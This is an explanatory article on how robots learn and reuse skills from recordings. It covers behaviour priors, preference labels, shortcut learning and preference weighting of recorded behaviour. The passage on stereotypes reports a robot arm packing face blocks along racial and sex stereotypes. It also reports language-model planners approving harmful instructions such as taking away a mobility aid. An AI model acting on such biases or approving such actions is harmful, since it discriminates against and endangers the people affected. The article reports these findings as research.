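# Aligning Reusable Robot Skills with Human Intent

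## How robots learn skills and reuse them

Skill reuse is a family of robot learning methods in which a robot first learns short behaviours from recorded data and later uses them for tasks the recordings did not cover. The main aim is to shorten training. Robots learn slowly by trial and error, and every trial on real hardware takes time, while laboratories and companies already have large stocks of recordings of robots doing other jobs.

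Suppose a household robot has learned to open cupboards, lift crockery and carry things across a room from recordings of operators steering it by remote control through a few hundred kitchen chores. Each of these behaviours is a *skill*, a short, reusable sequence of usually about ten or more low-level actions (small commands to the joints and the gripper) that the controller chooses as one unit. If somebody asks the robot to clear a table, which it was never recorded doing, it has to find out which skills to run and in what order, but it doesn't have to learn from scratch how to close its gripper around a cup. Clearing the table is a *downstream task*, a new task for which the robot reuses skills it learned earlier.

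The recordings also show which behaviours tend to occur in which situations. If the gripper already holds the handle of a kettle, lifting is a more promising next move than sweeping. A *behaviour prior* captures this pattern as a learned probability distribution over actions or skills in a given situation, which then guides learning on new tasks. It is a "prior" in the statistical sense because it describes what to expect before there is any evidence from the new task.

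*Human intent* means what the people concerned want the robot to do and to avoid, including what they never state. Someone who says "clear the table" wants the plates removed, but doesn't want the robot to tip over a half-full glass or take a plate from a guest who is still eating, and won't mention either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses nearly the same example, a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. It argues that a simple scoring rule for such a job will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the people who wrote the rule.

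### Learning by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning is the standard method for learning a task by practice. At each step, the robot observes a state *s*, picks an action *a* according to its policy π(*a*|*s*), a probability distribution over actions, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward per attempt. Many algorithms also learn a value function Q(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total reward the robot will receive if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards.

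In the simplest set-up, the reward is 1 when the table is clear and 0 until then. A robot that moves its joints at random will almost never clear the table, so it has no success to learn from. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, on simulated tasks such as putting a can in a pan. Without earlier data, it made no progress on any of them. Skills and behaviour priors are a way to overcome this problem.

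### Compressing recordings into skills

A common design is the latent skill model. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) presents a version called SPiRL (Skill-Prior RL). SPiRL samples pieces of a fixed length *H* from the recordings and treats the sequence of actions in each piece as a skill. The recordings don't need task names, rewards or marks showing where one chore ends and the next begins.

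One neural network, the encoder, compresses the action sequence into a short vector of numbers called the latent skill variable *z*. A second network, the decoder, turns *z* back into *H* actions. In SPiRL, *z* has ten numbers. The simulated kitchen robot in the same study takes nine numbers per action, so even a sequence of ten actions has ninety, and the encoder can keep only what distinguishes one movement from another. After training, the value of *z* selects which movement the decoder produces, such as a reach to the left or a turn of the wrist.

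Many versions also give the decoder the current state, so that the same *z* can produce different joint movements depending on where the cup stands. *Skill Preferences* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a method that brings human judgement into skill learning, uses such a decoder. Pertsch and colleagues tried one and found that it could make later learning less stable. They guessed that this was because a high-level policy is harder to train when the same *z* leads to different actions in different places.

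Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded actions, that is, the probability that the model assigns to what the robot in the recording actually did. With **a** for the recorded action sequence and τ for the recorded snippet of states and actions, the objective with a state-conditioned decoder is

$$\log p(\mathbf{a}\mid s)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(\mathbf{a}\mid s,z)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

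Training aims to raise the left side, but computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible *z*. Training therefore raises the right side, which is a true lower bound on the left when β equals 1. The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the recorded actions; SPiRL's implementation measures this by the squared difference between recorded and reconstructed actions. The second term uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when the two are identical. This term keeps the encoder's output *q* near a standard bell curve *p*(*z*), so that a *z* drawn at random from that curve still decodes into something like recorded behaviour. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms.

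SPiRL adds a third network, the skill prior *p*(*z*|*s*), which receives only the current state and learns to predict which values of *z* the encoder assigned to recordings that started from similar states. Pertsch and colleagues chose the direction of the KL divergence in its training so that the prior covers all the skills observed in a situation, not just the most common one.

Some behaviour priors don't use *z*. In *Keep Doing What Worked*, Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020) fit a distribution over single actions. In their basic version, they too choose the parameters that make the recorded actions most probable.

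### Reuse by choosing z

One way to reuse the model is to freeze the decoder and train a new *high-level policy* that outputs only *z*. The policy selects a *z* based on the current state, the decoder generates the corresponding actions, and the process repeats. The learning algorithm can treat the frozen decoder as part of the environment. If each skill lasts *H* actions, the high-level policy makes only one decision for every *H* actions.

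PARROT, the method of Singh and colleagues, relies on this form of reuse alone, although each *z* in it yields one action and not a sequence, so it is strictly a prior over actions. A function *f* turns *z* and the current camera image into an action, *a* = *f*(*z*; *s*). Singh and colleagues built *f* to be invertible, meaning that for every possible action there is some *z* that produces it. Invertibility also lets them compute the likelihood exactly, without a lower bound:

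$$p(a\mid s)=p_z\big(f^{-1}(a;s)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(a;s)}{\partial a}\right|$$

To find how probable an action is, the method runs it backwards through *f*, looks up how probable the resulting *z* is under a bell curve, and corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes space at that point. When a new task begins, the policy draws *z* from the same bell curve, so the arm starts by reaching for objects, as the arm in the recordings did. It then only has to learn which object to pick up and where to put it.

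The data came from scripted, partly random controllers handling more than 50 everyday objects in simulation. Singh and colleagues kept only recordings that ended with an object grasped or moved, and collected 50,000 of them, each about five or six seconds long. PARROT then learned every test task, all of which used objects absent from the data, though it still needed thousands of trials to reach high success rates. It performed nearly as well with about 10,000 recordings as with the full set.

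The content of the recordings mattered more than their number. A prior trained only on grasping did very badly at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the data never showed the gripper opening. Invertibility guarantees that some *z* opens the gripper, but not that the robot is likely to find it by chance.

The technique has carried over to much larger models. In *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) used π0, a general-purpose robot model with 3.3 billion parameters that produces actions by gradually refining random noise. They left π0 unchanged and trained a small policy to choose the noise, which serves as *z*. On a real arm, success at switching on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 attempts to 18 of 20 after 80 practice episodes. Success at putting a spoon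 on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65 episodes. These samples are small, and the spoon result alone would be weak evidence of improvement.

*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) objects that this procedure needs several extra networks and careful tuning, and that it fails when applied directly to the large action spaces of such models. It instead searches for a single noise vector and uses it in every situation. Current work on robot hands also freezes decoders. *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reuses one pretrained action decoder for brush alignment, door lifting and two-armed assembly.

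### Reuse by penalty

Choosing *z* makes each decision bigger, but the space of skills can still be too large to search. Pertsch and colleagues found that a high-level policy exploring this space without guidance only rarely stacked a block. So SPiRL also charges the high-level policy for departing from the skill prior. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \tilde r(s_t,z_t)-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z\mid s_t)\,\|\,p(z\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

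where *r̃* is the reward collected while a skill runs and α is the price of departure. At α = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning. When α is very large the policy simply copies the prior. Pertsch and colleagues do not fix α by hand: they set a target for the divergence, and an automatic rule moves α up or down to meet it.

For a single decision the best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(z\mid s)=\frac{p(z\mid s)\,\exp\big(r(s,z)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)}$$

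with *Z*(*s*) the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line. Substituting this π* into the objective for a single decision turns it into α log *Z*(*s*) − α *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the kitchen recordings show operators dragging plates 80% of the time and lifting them 20% of the time, and that on the new task lifting earns a reward of 1 and dragging earns 0. At α = 1, lifting gets a weight of 0.2 × *e*, about 0.54, against 0.8 for dragging, so the best policy lifts with a probability of about 40% and still drags more often than it lifts. The probability of lifting rises to 65% at α = 0.5 and to above 99.9% at α = 0.1. The prior favors skills that are common in the recordings, whether or not anybody liked them, and a skill with a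 prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever reward it would earn.

In a task with many steps, the immediate reward is replaced by Q, an estimate of all the reward that follows an action. Siegel and colleagues' solution is the prior multiplied by exp(Q/η), where η is a temperature with the same role as α. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) start from the same solution to train a large robot model, but they replace Q with the "advantage" of an action, which is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average.

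Pertsch and colleagues tested SPiRL on simulated maze navigation, block stacking and kitchen tasks. For the maze, they recorded 85,000 trajectories in small, randomly generated layouts and then set a goal in a maze four times larger. Of the methods compared, only SPiRL reached it. In the stacking task, SPiRL stacked 3.5 blocks on average, against 1.5 for the best alternative. In the kitchen, it used data from 400 remote-controlled sequences and learned to carry out four operations in an order that the recordings did not contain.

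The penalty itself also mattered. A policy that started from the skill prior but trained without the penalty soon drifted away from the prior and learned far more slowly. A single prior learned from the maze data could be reused for three different goals, with close to 100% success on each. None of these experiments used a physical robot.

### Scoring behaviour from preference labels

Both forms of reuse assume that somebody has supplied a reward for the new task. That is easy for stacking blocks but harder for clearing a table the way its owner would like. An alternative is to ask people to judge examples. A *preference label* is a person's judgement of which of two recorded behaviours is better, or of whether a single behaviour is acceptable. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. People took three to five seconds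 on average to answer.

The usual way to turn such answers into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every clip a hidden score *R*, here the sum of a learned reward over the steps of the clip, and assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If a clip of the robot carrying a glass upright scores 2 and a clip of it pushing the glass along the table scores 1, the model predicts that people choose the first clip about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 points would give 95%, and equal scores give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate who will win.

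During training, the labels are known, and the network is adjusted until its scores make those labels probable. In the example, the training loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chose A, and 1.31 if they chose B, so a choice of B shifts the scores further. The result is a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to score behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then use its output as the reward.

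People also make mistakes when they answer, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer is random. This caps the predicted agreement at 95%, however large the gap in scores. The model also uses one scoring rule to explain all labels, which is a deeper simplification. If one member of the household cares about speed and another about protecting the china, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

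The formula has hardly changed since. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) uses the same equation and loss to steer a robot towards skills that people prefer. Wang and colleagues apply the formula to sequences of skills instead of single actions.

### Large robot models are behaviour priors too

Much of today's robot learning uses vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained networks that map camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) define a VLA as a system that requires both images and language as input and directly generates control commands. They explicitly exclude systems in which a model only picks from a list of pretrained skills. They describe RT-1, trained on 130,000 episodes of 700 tasks, as the first model to unify a broad range of robot tasks in this way. Its successor,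 RT-2, started from a network pretrained on images and text from the internet. *VLA-Δ* (2026) lists OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1 among the later models of this type.

By that definition a VLA has no list of skills to choose from, but it is still a behaviour prior. It is a probability distribution over actions, given an image and an instruction, that developers fit to recorded demonstrations and then adapt to new tasks. π0 outputs 50 actions at a time, which is about the size of a skill. *PriorVLA* (2026) describes "reusable motor priors" in the part of a pretrained model that generates actions, and keeps a frozen copy of that part while training a second copy on the downstream task. Amin and colleagues pretrained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then specialised it to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

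According to *LA4VLA* (2026), it is unclear whether these models learn an action prior that depends on the instruction or treat language as a weak hint beside the camera image. *APT* (2026) suggests that language may have little influence because a recording contains hundreds of images and actions but usually only one sentence, so a network can often predict the next action from the image alone. To the extent that this happens, the robot's actions depend mainly on what operators usually did in similar scenes, and only loosely on the current instruction.

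### What the likelihood leaves out

Latent skill models, invertible mappings and most VLAs are first trained to assign high probability to the recorded actions. The training formulas contain states, actions and *z*, but no term for whether anybody approved of the actions. If operators drag plates because lifting them by remote control is tedious, a model that drags plates will score better than one that lifts them.

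Human intent does have some influence on what the robot learns. Singh and colleagues kept only the recordings that ended with an object grasped or moved, which selected for the outcome regardless of how roughly the arm got there. A reward on the downstream task can also pull the policy away from a bad habit, but only if the reward measures that habit. In the example with the plates, the prior hindered the correction even though the reward did measure the habit.

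Poor data worsen the results. Siegel and colleagues note that mixed datasets can contain behaviour that is harmful for the task. When Pertsch and colleagues replaced half of their block-stacking data with random movement, the average stack fell from 3.5 blocks to 2, and with three quarters random it fell to 1. Consistent careless habits are harder to notice than random movement, and a model trained with a likelihood objective learns them as readily as good habits.

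The likelihood objective measures how well a model reproduces the behavior in its training data, not whether that behavior is what people wanted. The open question is how to build human intent into the skill library itself, before robots reuse those skills in every new task.

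## How accidents of the dataset become habits of the robot

Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for matching how often each behaviour occurs in the recordings. Here is an invented example. Operators record 1,000 transfers of a full cup from the worktop to the table. In 700 of them they keep the cup level, and in 300 they hurry and tilt it. If all the transfers look alike to the camera at the start, the model has to give the careless motion a single probability *p*, and the log-likelihood of the recordings is

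$$300\log p+700\log(1-p)$$

The log-likelihood is highest where 300/*p* equals 700/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.3. A model that always kept the cup level would score minus infinity, because it would assign zero probability to 300 things that happened.

The calculation assumes a model flexible enough to keep the two motions separate. In *π0.7*, a report on a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn that naive training on recordings with many strategies produces a model that averages them. Such a model could tilt the cup slightly every time.

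A 30% rate may sound tolerable for one cup. But if the robot draws each transfer independently from the prior, a chain of ten is free of carelessness in only 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, of runs. (If the model also sees its own recent movements, careless transfers may cluster, and more runs will be entirely clean or entirely careless.)

Now a new task reuses this prior, and its reward favours the quicker, careless motion by 1. With the penalty weight α at 0.5, the formula for the best single decision multiplies the odds of carelessness by *e*<sup>1/0.5</sup>, about 7.4:

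$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2}+0.7}\approx 0.76$$

The careless share rises from 30% to about 76%, and the chance of ten clean transfers in a row falls below one in a million. Here the reward favors the habit, whereas in the earlier example with the plates it opposed the habit and the prior slowed the correction.

A designer can create such a reward without intending to. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 on completion and discounts it for every step the robot takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward is 0.61 for finishing after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. That difference alone would raise the careless share to 41%.

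### Four faults that need different cures

Careless cup transfers are competent but unwanted behaviour. The cup reaches the table, so a filter that keeps only successful recordings keeps the careless ones too. Somebody has to judge the movement as well as its result.

Random noise, meaning movements that served no purpose, is an easier problem. Pertsch and colleagues, for example, mixed random motion into their block-stacking data. Such movements seldom finish a task, so checking outcomes or having a person take a quick look catches much of the noise. Wang and colleagues used random noise in their kitchen test, which combined 601 expert recordings with 601 random ones.

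A spurious cue is a feature of the scene that happens to predict the action but has no bearing on what the person wants. Suppose operators carried cups only in a white kitchen and plates only in a blue one. A robot that learned to fetch a cup whenever it was in the white kitchen would match every recording, but it would also fetch a cup when someone there asked for a plate. Each recording may be flawless, so approving or rejecting recordings individually is unlikely to reveal that the dataset has no plates in the white kitchen and no cups in the blue one. The remedy is to collect or construct examples of the missing combinations.

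Omissions are things nobody recorded. No operator carries a full cup over a sleeping baby to show that a robot must not do it, and few recordings show a robot stopping because a child has reached for the cup. Deleting bad recordings can't supply this information, which has to come from other sources, such as deliberate bad examples, explicit rules or a person watching. Later work on negative examples found that a prior trained only on successes can even favour unsafe actions.

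### When the scene gives the answer away

Researchers call reliance on spurious cues shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for its causes in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes collected by separate teams. In simulation, they told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently picked up a Coke instead. The Coke task appears only in a different part of the pool from the spoon task.

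Their explanation is that each team's data come with their own scenes, camera positions and narrow range of tasks. A network that recognises the laboratory can guess the task without reading the instruction. To put a number on this, let *u* stand for what should determine the action, such as the instruction and the position of the object, and *v* for what should not, such as the viewpoint. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no values of either, and in which *u* and *v* are independent within each sub-dataset, the normalised mutual information is

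$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

Mutual information *I* measures how much you learn about one variable from knowing the other. Entropy *H* measures variety in bits. A variable with one fixed value has 0 bits, and one with four equally common values has 2. *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* inside the two sub-datasets. If each team used one camera position and recorded one task, *C* is 0 and the ratio is 1, so you can predict the task exactly from the viewpoint. If each team used four positions and four tasks, all equally common, *C* is 8 and the ratio falls to one third.

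Despite that drop, the mutual information is one bit in both cases, because every viewpoint still reveals which team made the recording. In this two-part model, it falls to zero only when both teams show the same viewpoints, or the same tasks, in the same proportions. Overlap between sub-datasets matters at least as much as variety within them, and Xing and colleagues derive a second formula to support this.

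They then tested the idea on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on one object filmed only from viewpoint A and another filmed only from viewpoint B, then swapping the viewpoints. Success was 20%, and the robot often carried out the task paired with that viewpoint in training. When they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both viewpoints, success on the swapped pairings rose to 75% and the robot stopped carrying out the wrong task. The added demonstrations did not contain the test combinations, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Adding synthetic images of each scene from the other viewpoint helped less, with success at 55%.

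More varied data can also make things worse. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. A small VLA's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. The extra viewpoints added variety, but they also gave the network ten reliable cues instead of two.

### Words as labels for routines

Most tests of robot models would miss such a shortcut. In a pilot experiment, *LangForce* (2026) trained a model on camera images alone, without instructions, and the model succeeded on 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated household tasks. The same kind of model reached 47.8% with instructions. If each scene suggests only one task, a robot can succeed without using the words, so its success rate is almost no evidence of whether it used them. *Language2Drive* (2026) suggests that driving models can do without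 the instruction for the same reason.

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built the scenes in *RoboFollow* so that the robot needs the instruction to know which task to do. They measure this by the entropy of the task given the starting scene, which is zero if a scene allows one task and 4 bits if it allows sixteen equally common ones. Their training set averages 3.78 bits, against 0.88 for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. They fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 episodes, then tested them with a changed layout, instruction or both, while keeping the required movements within the range the models had practised. An "intent score" records whether the robot went for the right target, even if it failed to grasp it properly.

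On tasks about spatial relations, such as picking the object to the left of another, π0 had an intent score of 98.2% in familiar layouts. Its score fell to 0.0% when the experimenters swapped the positions of the objects, while that of its successor, π0.5, fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. In a small pilot, a real robot also did worse on new instructions, succeeding in 6 of 40 attempts compared with 20 of 40 on trained ones, though the two sets of instructions were not matched in difficulty.

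The models do respond to language. When π0.5 was given an empty instruction, its average intent score across all the tests fell from 55.7% to 12.3%. A more likely failure than ignoring language is that a model associates a word with a routine. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a case in which the red object was always at the bottom during training, so "red" occurred with a downward movement. When the experimenters moved the red object to the top, the word still made the arm move downwards. Likewise, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that models given a new instruction in a familiar scene tend to carry out the well-practised task instead.

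Robots are worst at following instructions about how to do a task, so a person who sees a robot carelessly tilting a cup may not be able to correct the habit by saying "keep it level". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates these instructions from instructions about what to do, and finds that current VLAs do not clearly follow them. Guo and colleagues tested something close to this by specifying waypoints and final orientations. Five of their nine models completed more than 80% of the instructions they had trained on, but none completed more than 2% of the instructions that combined the same elements in new ways.

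Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a change at run time can help. *When Vision Overrides Language* proposes mixing the model's actions with those of a policy that sees only the images, to strengthen the influence of the words, and reports consistent improvements in simulation and on real robots. Guo and colleagues tried a related technique on π0.5, and the model's intent score on one set of trained tasks fell from 93.6% to 55.9%. They suggest that the image-only prediction is a useful baseline when the scene has an obvious default task, but little more than a guess when sixteen tasks are possible. If so, the technique may work best in scenes that already suggest one task, where the robot depends least on the instruction.

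### Stereotypes from a pretrained component

A robot can also acquire unwanted behaviour that isn't in its own recordings. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues audited CLIPort, a method for moving objects on a table. CLIPort learns movements from demonstrations, but it relies on CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on captioned images from the internet, to connect words with camera images. CLIP's weights stay fixed while CLIPort trains, so learning to pack boxes doesn't change CLIP's associations.

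Hundt and colleagues placed two blocks in front of a simulated arm. Each block showed a face from a set of 597 photographs of people who had classified their own race and sex. The arm received one of 62 commands of the form "pack the doctor block in the brown box". Across 1.3 million trials, it packed blocks with men's faces about 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40% of the time. Differences were statistically significant in 27 of the 28 comparisons between groups defined by race and sex.

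The choices also changed with the wording. The arm picked Black men's faces about 10% more often for "criminal block" than for the neutral "person block", and Latino men's faces about 10% more often for "janitor block". It was less likely to choose women of any ethnicity for "doctor block". It was significantly more likely to choose Black women and Latinas for "homemaker block".

This behaviour is competent, since the arm picks up a block and packs it as asked, but it is unwanted. Hundt and colleagues attribute it to an association in CLIP's training data. Reviewing the robot's demonstrations would not reveal that association.

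A model that learns only from completed packing jobs also has no examples of declining one. A face doesn't show whether somebody is a criminal or a doctor, so neither block in the experiment is a correct answer, and Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should decline. It packed neither block in only 33% of trials, and even that is weak evidence of refusal, because the count includes any trial in which the arm packed nothing, whatever the reason. The researchers point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would score 100%.

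The audit covers only one method, in simulation, with racial categories drawn from the United States and only two options for sex. It shows that a stereotype can pass from a pretrained network into a robot's choices, but not how often this happens in homes or warehouses.

A follow-up paper, *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024), tested several large language models of the kind researchers have proposed for planning robot tasks. The models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". All of the models failed the safety tests, approving instructions such as taking away somebody's mobility aid. The tests examined the models' text output, not a robot's movements, and the models are now at least two years old.

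### Whether more data would help

Many robotics researchers expect larger and more varied datasets to dilute these faults. In the cup example, more data help if the new recordings are better than the old ones, which somebody has to ensure. Another 1,000 transfers by the same operators would leave the careless share at 30% and only make the estimate more precise. Adding 9,000 careful transfers would reduce the careless share to 3%. On the new task that favours speed, with the same α, the share would then be about 19% instead of 76%.

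A stronger argument is that imperfect recordings can be useful. *COG* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gave a robot a large, unlabelled collection of imperfect scripted behaviours, along with separate data for a new task. The method assigned a reward of zero to everything in the old collection and used reinforcement learning to find which parts led towards situations where the new task could succeed. A robot that had learned to take an object out of an open drawer could then cope with a closed one, because the old data included drawers being opened. The value of a behaviour depends on where it leads, so random movements do little damage. But the only reward was 1 for completing the task, so a careless transfer that reaches the table earns the same reward as a careful one.

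Ai and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on recordings of mixed quality. They trained π0.7 on good demonstrations, poor demonstrations, failures, and episodes that earlier models had produced. They labeled each episode with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and labeled the segments where the robot made a mistake. The model learns which movements go with each label. At run time, the operators request a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

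A version of π0.7 trained without the labels did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, most clearly in successes per hour. A version trained with the labels but without the robot-generated episodes also did worse, so the mixed data helped once the labels separated good episodes from bad. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.7, ran these tests itself.

In the cup example, labels would separate careful transfers from careless ones. If annotators marked all 300 careless transfers, a request for careful ones would draw on the other 700, and the careless share would in principle fall to zero. If they missed 100, then 100 of the 800 transfers marked careful would be careless, or 12.5%. Labels protect only against faults that annotators notice and count against the score. The run-time settings for π0.7 also favor speed, with a target duration shorter than about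 85% of the recorded episodes for the task. If annotators gave full marks to a hurried transfer because nothing spilled, a request for a fast, high-quality transfer would select the habit that the household dislikes.

π0.7 also made progress against spurious cues. Its training data showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Asked to do the reverse, it did significantly better than the company's earlier models, and it also did better in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen. It differs from those models in its data, its labels and its use of generated images of the next goal, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

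The case for broader data is strongest for spurious cues, though in the experiments variety and overlap helped more than volume. When Guo and colleagues raised the number of demonstrations per task from 25 to 50, π0.5's intent scores rose slightly everywhere, but the gap between trained and recombined instructions stayed at about 55 percentage points. Using five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised the score from 41.5% to 53.0% when both layout and wording were new, but barely changed it when only the wording was new. These tests varied only the fine-tuning data, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether broader data would do better. Xing and colleagues argue that adding data with the same fragmented structure can even harm generalisation.

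For random noise, the evidence supports only the claim that a large, imperfect dataset is usable if a reward or a quality label separates the good parts from the bad. Neither COG nor π0.7 shows that more data alone can make up for noise, and in the block-stacking tests by Pertsch and colleagues, performance fell as the share of random data grew.

None of these experiments shows that scale alone reduces competent but unwanted behaviour. There is some evidence that it makes stereotypes worse, as Azeem and colleagues cite work in which CLIP's biases grew worse as the model got larger. The experiments also don't show that scale fills in omissions. A larger collection will include more of the situations that operators meet, but operators take care to avoid the accidents that matter most, so those accidents stay rare in the data however many chores they record.

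## Weighting recorded behaviour by human preference

*Preference weighting* is one remedy for a behaviour prior that copies whatever is common in its recordings. It gives each recorded behaviour more or less influence in training, depending on how strongly a model predicts that people will approve of it. The idea goes back to Skill Preferences (SkiP), a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues. Earlier methods used human feedback only to teach the robot a new task, after that task had begun. SkiP also uses human feedback before then, to shape the skills themselves.

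A person looks at a sample of the recordings and marks each one as preferred or not. These labels concern single behaviours, unlike the pairs of clips that Christiano and colleagues used. A classifier *P* then learns to predict the marks. With *y* = 1 for a preferred recording τ and *y* = 0 for any other, training maximises

$$y\log P(\tau)+(1-y)\log\big(1-P(\tau)\big)$$

The classifier can then score every recording, including those nobody looked at. The skill model has the usual encoder and decoder and still trains on the whole dataset. The only change is that each snippet's term in the training objective has a weight that depends on *P*.

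### Deriving the weight

Take a single situation *s*. Write *p̄*(**a**|*s*) for the frequency of each action sequence in the recordings, and *w* for a score that measures how much people like it. The aim is a distribution *p* that scores as highly as possible on average without straying far from the recordings:

$$\max_p\;\sum_{\mathbf a}p(\mathbf a\mid s)\,w(\mathbf a,s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,\bar p\big)\le\delta$$

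Without the limit δ, the best *p* would put all its probability on the highest-scoring sequence, and the skill library would lose its variety. To enforce the limit, charge a price *T* for each unit of KL divergence. At the best *p*, moving a little probability from one sequence to another gains nothing, so the following expression must have the same value λ for every sequence:

$$w(\mathbf a,s)-T\Big(\log\frac{p(\mathbf a\mid s)}{\bar p(\mathbf a\mid s)}+1\Big)=\lambda$$

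Solving for *p* gives

$$p^*(\mathbf a\mid s)=\frac{\bar p(\mathbf a\mid s)\,\exp\big(w(\mathbf a,s)/T\big)}{Z(s)}$$

This has the same form as the best single decision under a KL penalty, with the recordings in place of the prior and approval in place of reward. Wang and colleagues call *T* the temperature and choose it directly, which sets δ implicitly.

A network *q* still has to learn *p*\*, and nobody has recordings drawn from *p*\*, only from *p̄*. Minimising the divergence of *p*\* from *q* amounts to maximising the average of log *q* under *p*\*. That average can come from the existing recordings if each one counts exp(*w*/*T*) times:

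$$\max_q\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\big[\exp\big(w(\tau)/T\big)\,\log q(\mathbf a\mid s)\big]$$

This version drops *Z*(*s*), which makes no difference to a network flexible enough to fit every situation separately. A real network will fit the operators' actions less closely in situations where people disliked most of those actions, because those situations now carry little weight.

SkiP sets *w* = log *P*, so the weight is exp(log *P*/*T*) = *P*<sup>1/*T*</sup>. Wang and colleagues' final training objective multiplies each snippet's term by *P*, which is the case *T* = 1.

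### What the temperature can and can't remove

Suppose half of the recordings show wanted behaviour, which the classifier scores at 0.95, and half show unwanted behaviour, which it scores at 0.05. At *T* = 1, the unwanted half gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95), or 5%, of the total weight. Setting *T* = 0.5 squares every weight and cuts that share to 0.3%. Setting *T* = 2 takes the square root of every weight and raises the share to 19%.

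If the unwanted half of the recordings shows careless but competent behaviour, like the hurried transfers of a full cup, the cups still arrive and the classifier gives these recordings a score of 0.9.

| Temperature *T* | Share left if unwanted half scores 0.05 | Share left if unwanted half scores 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 49.3% |
| 1 | 5% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 47.3% |
| 0.1 | practically 0 | 36.8% |

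A low enough temperature would also get rid of the careless half, but reducing that half's share to 5% requires a temperature of about 0.018. At that setting, a recording scored 0.94 has only 56% of the weight of one scored 0.95. A classifier trained on a hundred or so labels is unlikely to be accurate to within 0.01, so its errors would largely determine what the robot learns.

Changing the question labellers answer affects the weighting far more than changing the temperature *T*. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 cup transfers were careless. If labellers mark whether a recording shows purposeful movement, and careless transfers score 0.9 while careful ones score 0.95, the careless share at *T* = 1 falls from 30% to 29%. If they mark whether they would want the robot to carry their own cup that way, and careless transfers score 0.05, the share falls to about 2%.

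A weight near zero leaves a recording with almost no influence on the model, but doesn't teach the model to avoid the recorded behaviour. A method has to train explicitly on unsafe data to do that.

### The kitchen test

Wang and colleagues tested SkiP on a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, using the 601 expert and 601 random recordings mentioned earlier. The expert recordings included opening the microwave and operating the stove. SkiP received labels for a tenth of all the recordings, about 120, and learned skills of ten actions each. The robot then had to learn six new tasks, which ranged from a single job, such as moving the kettle, to chains of three jobs.

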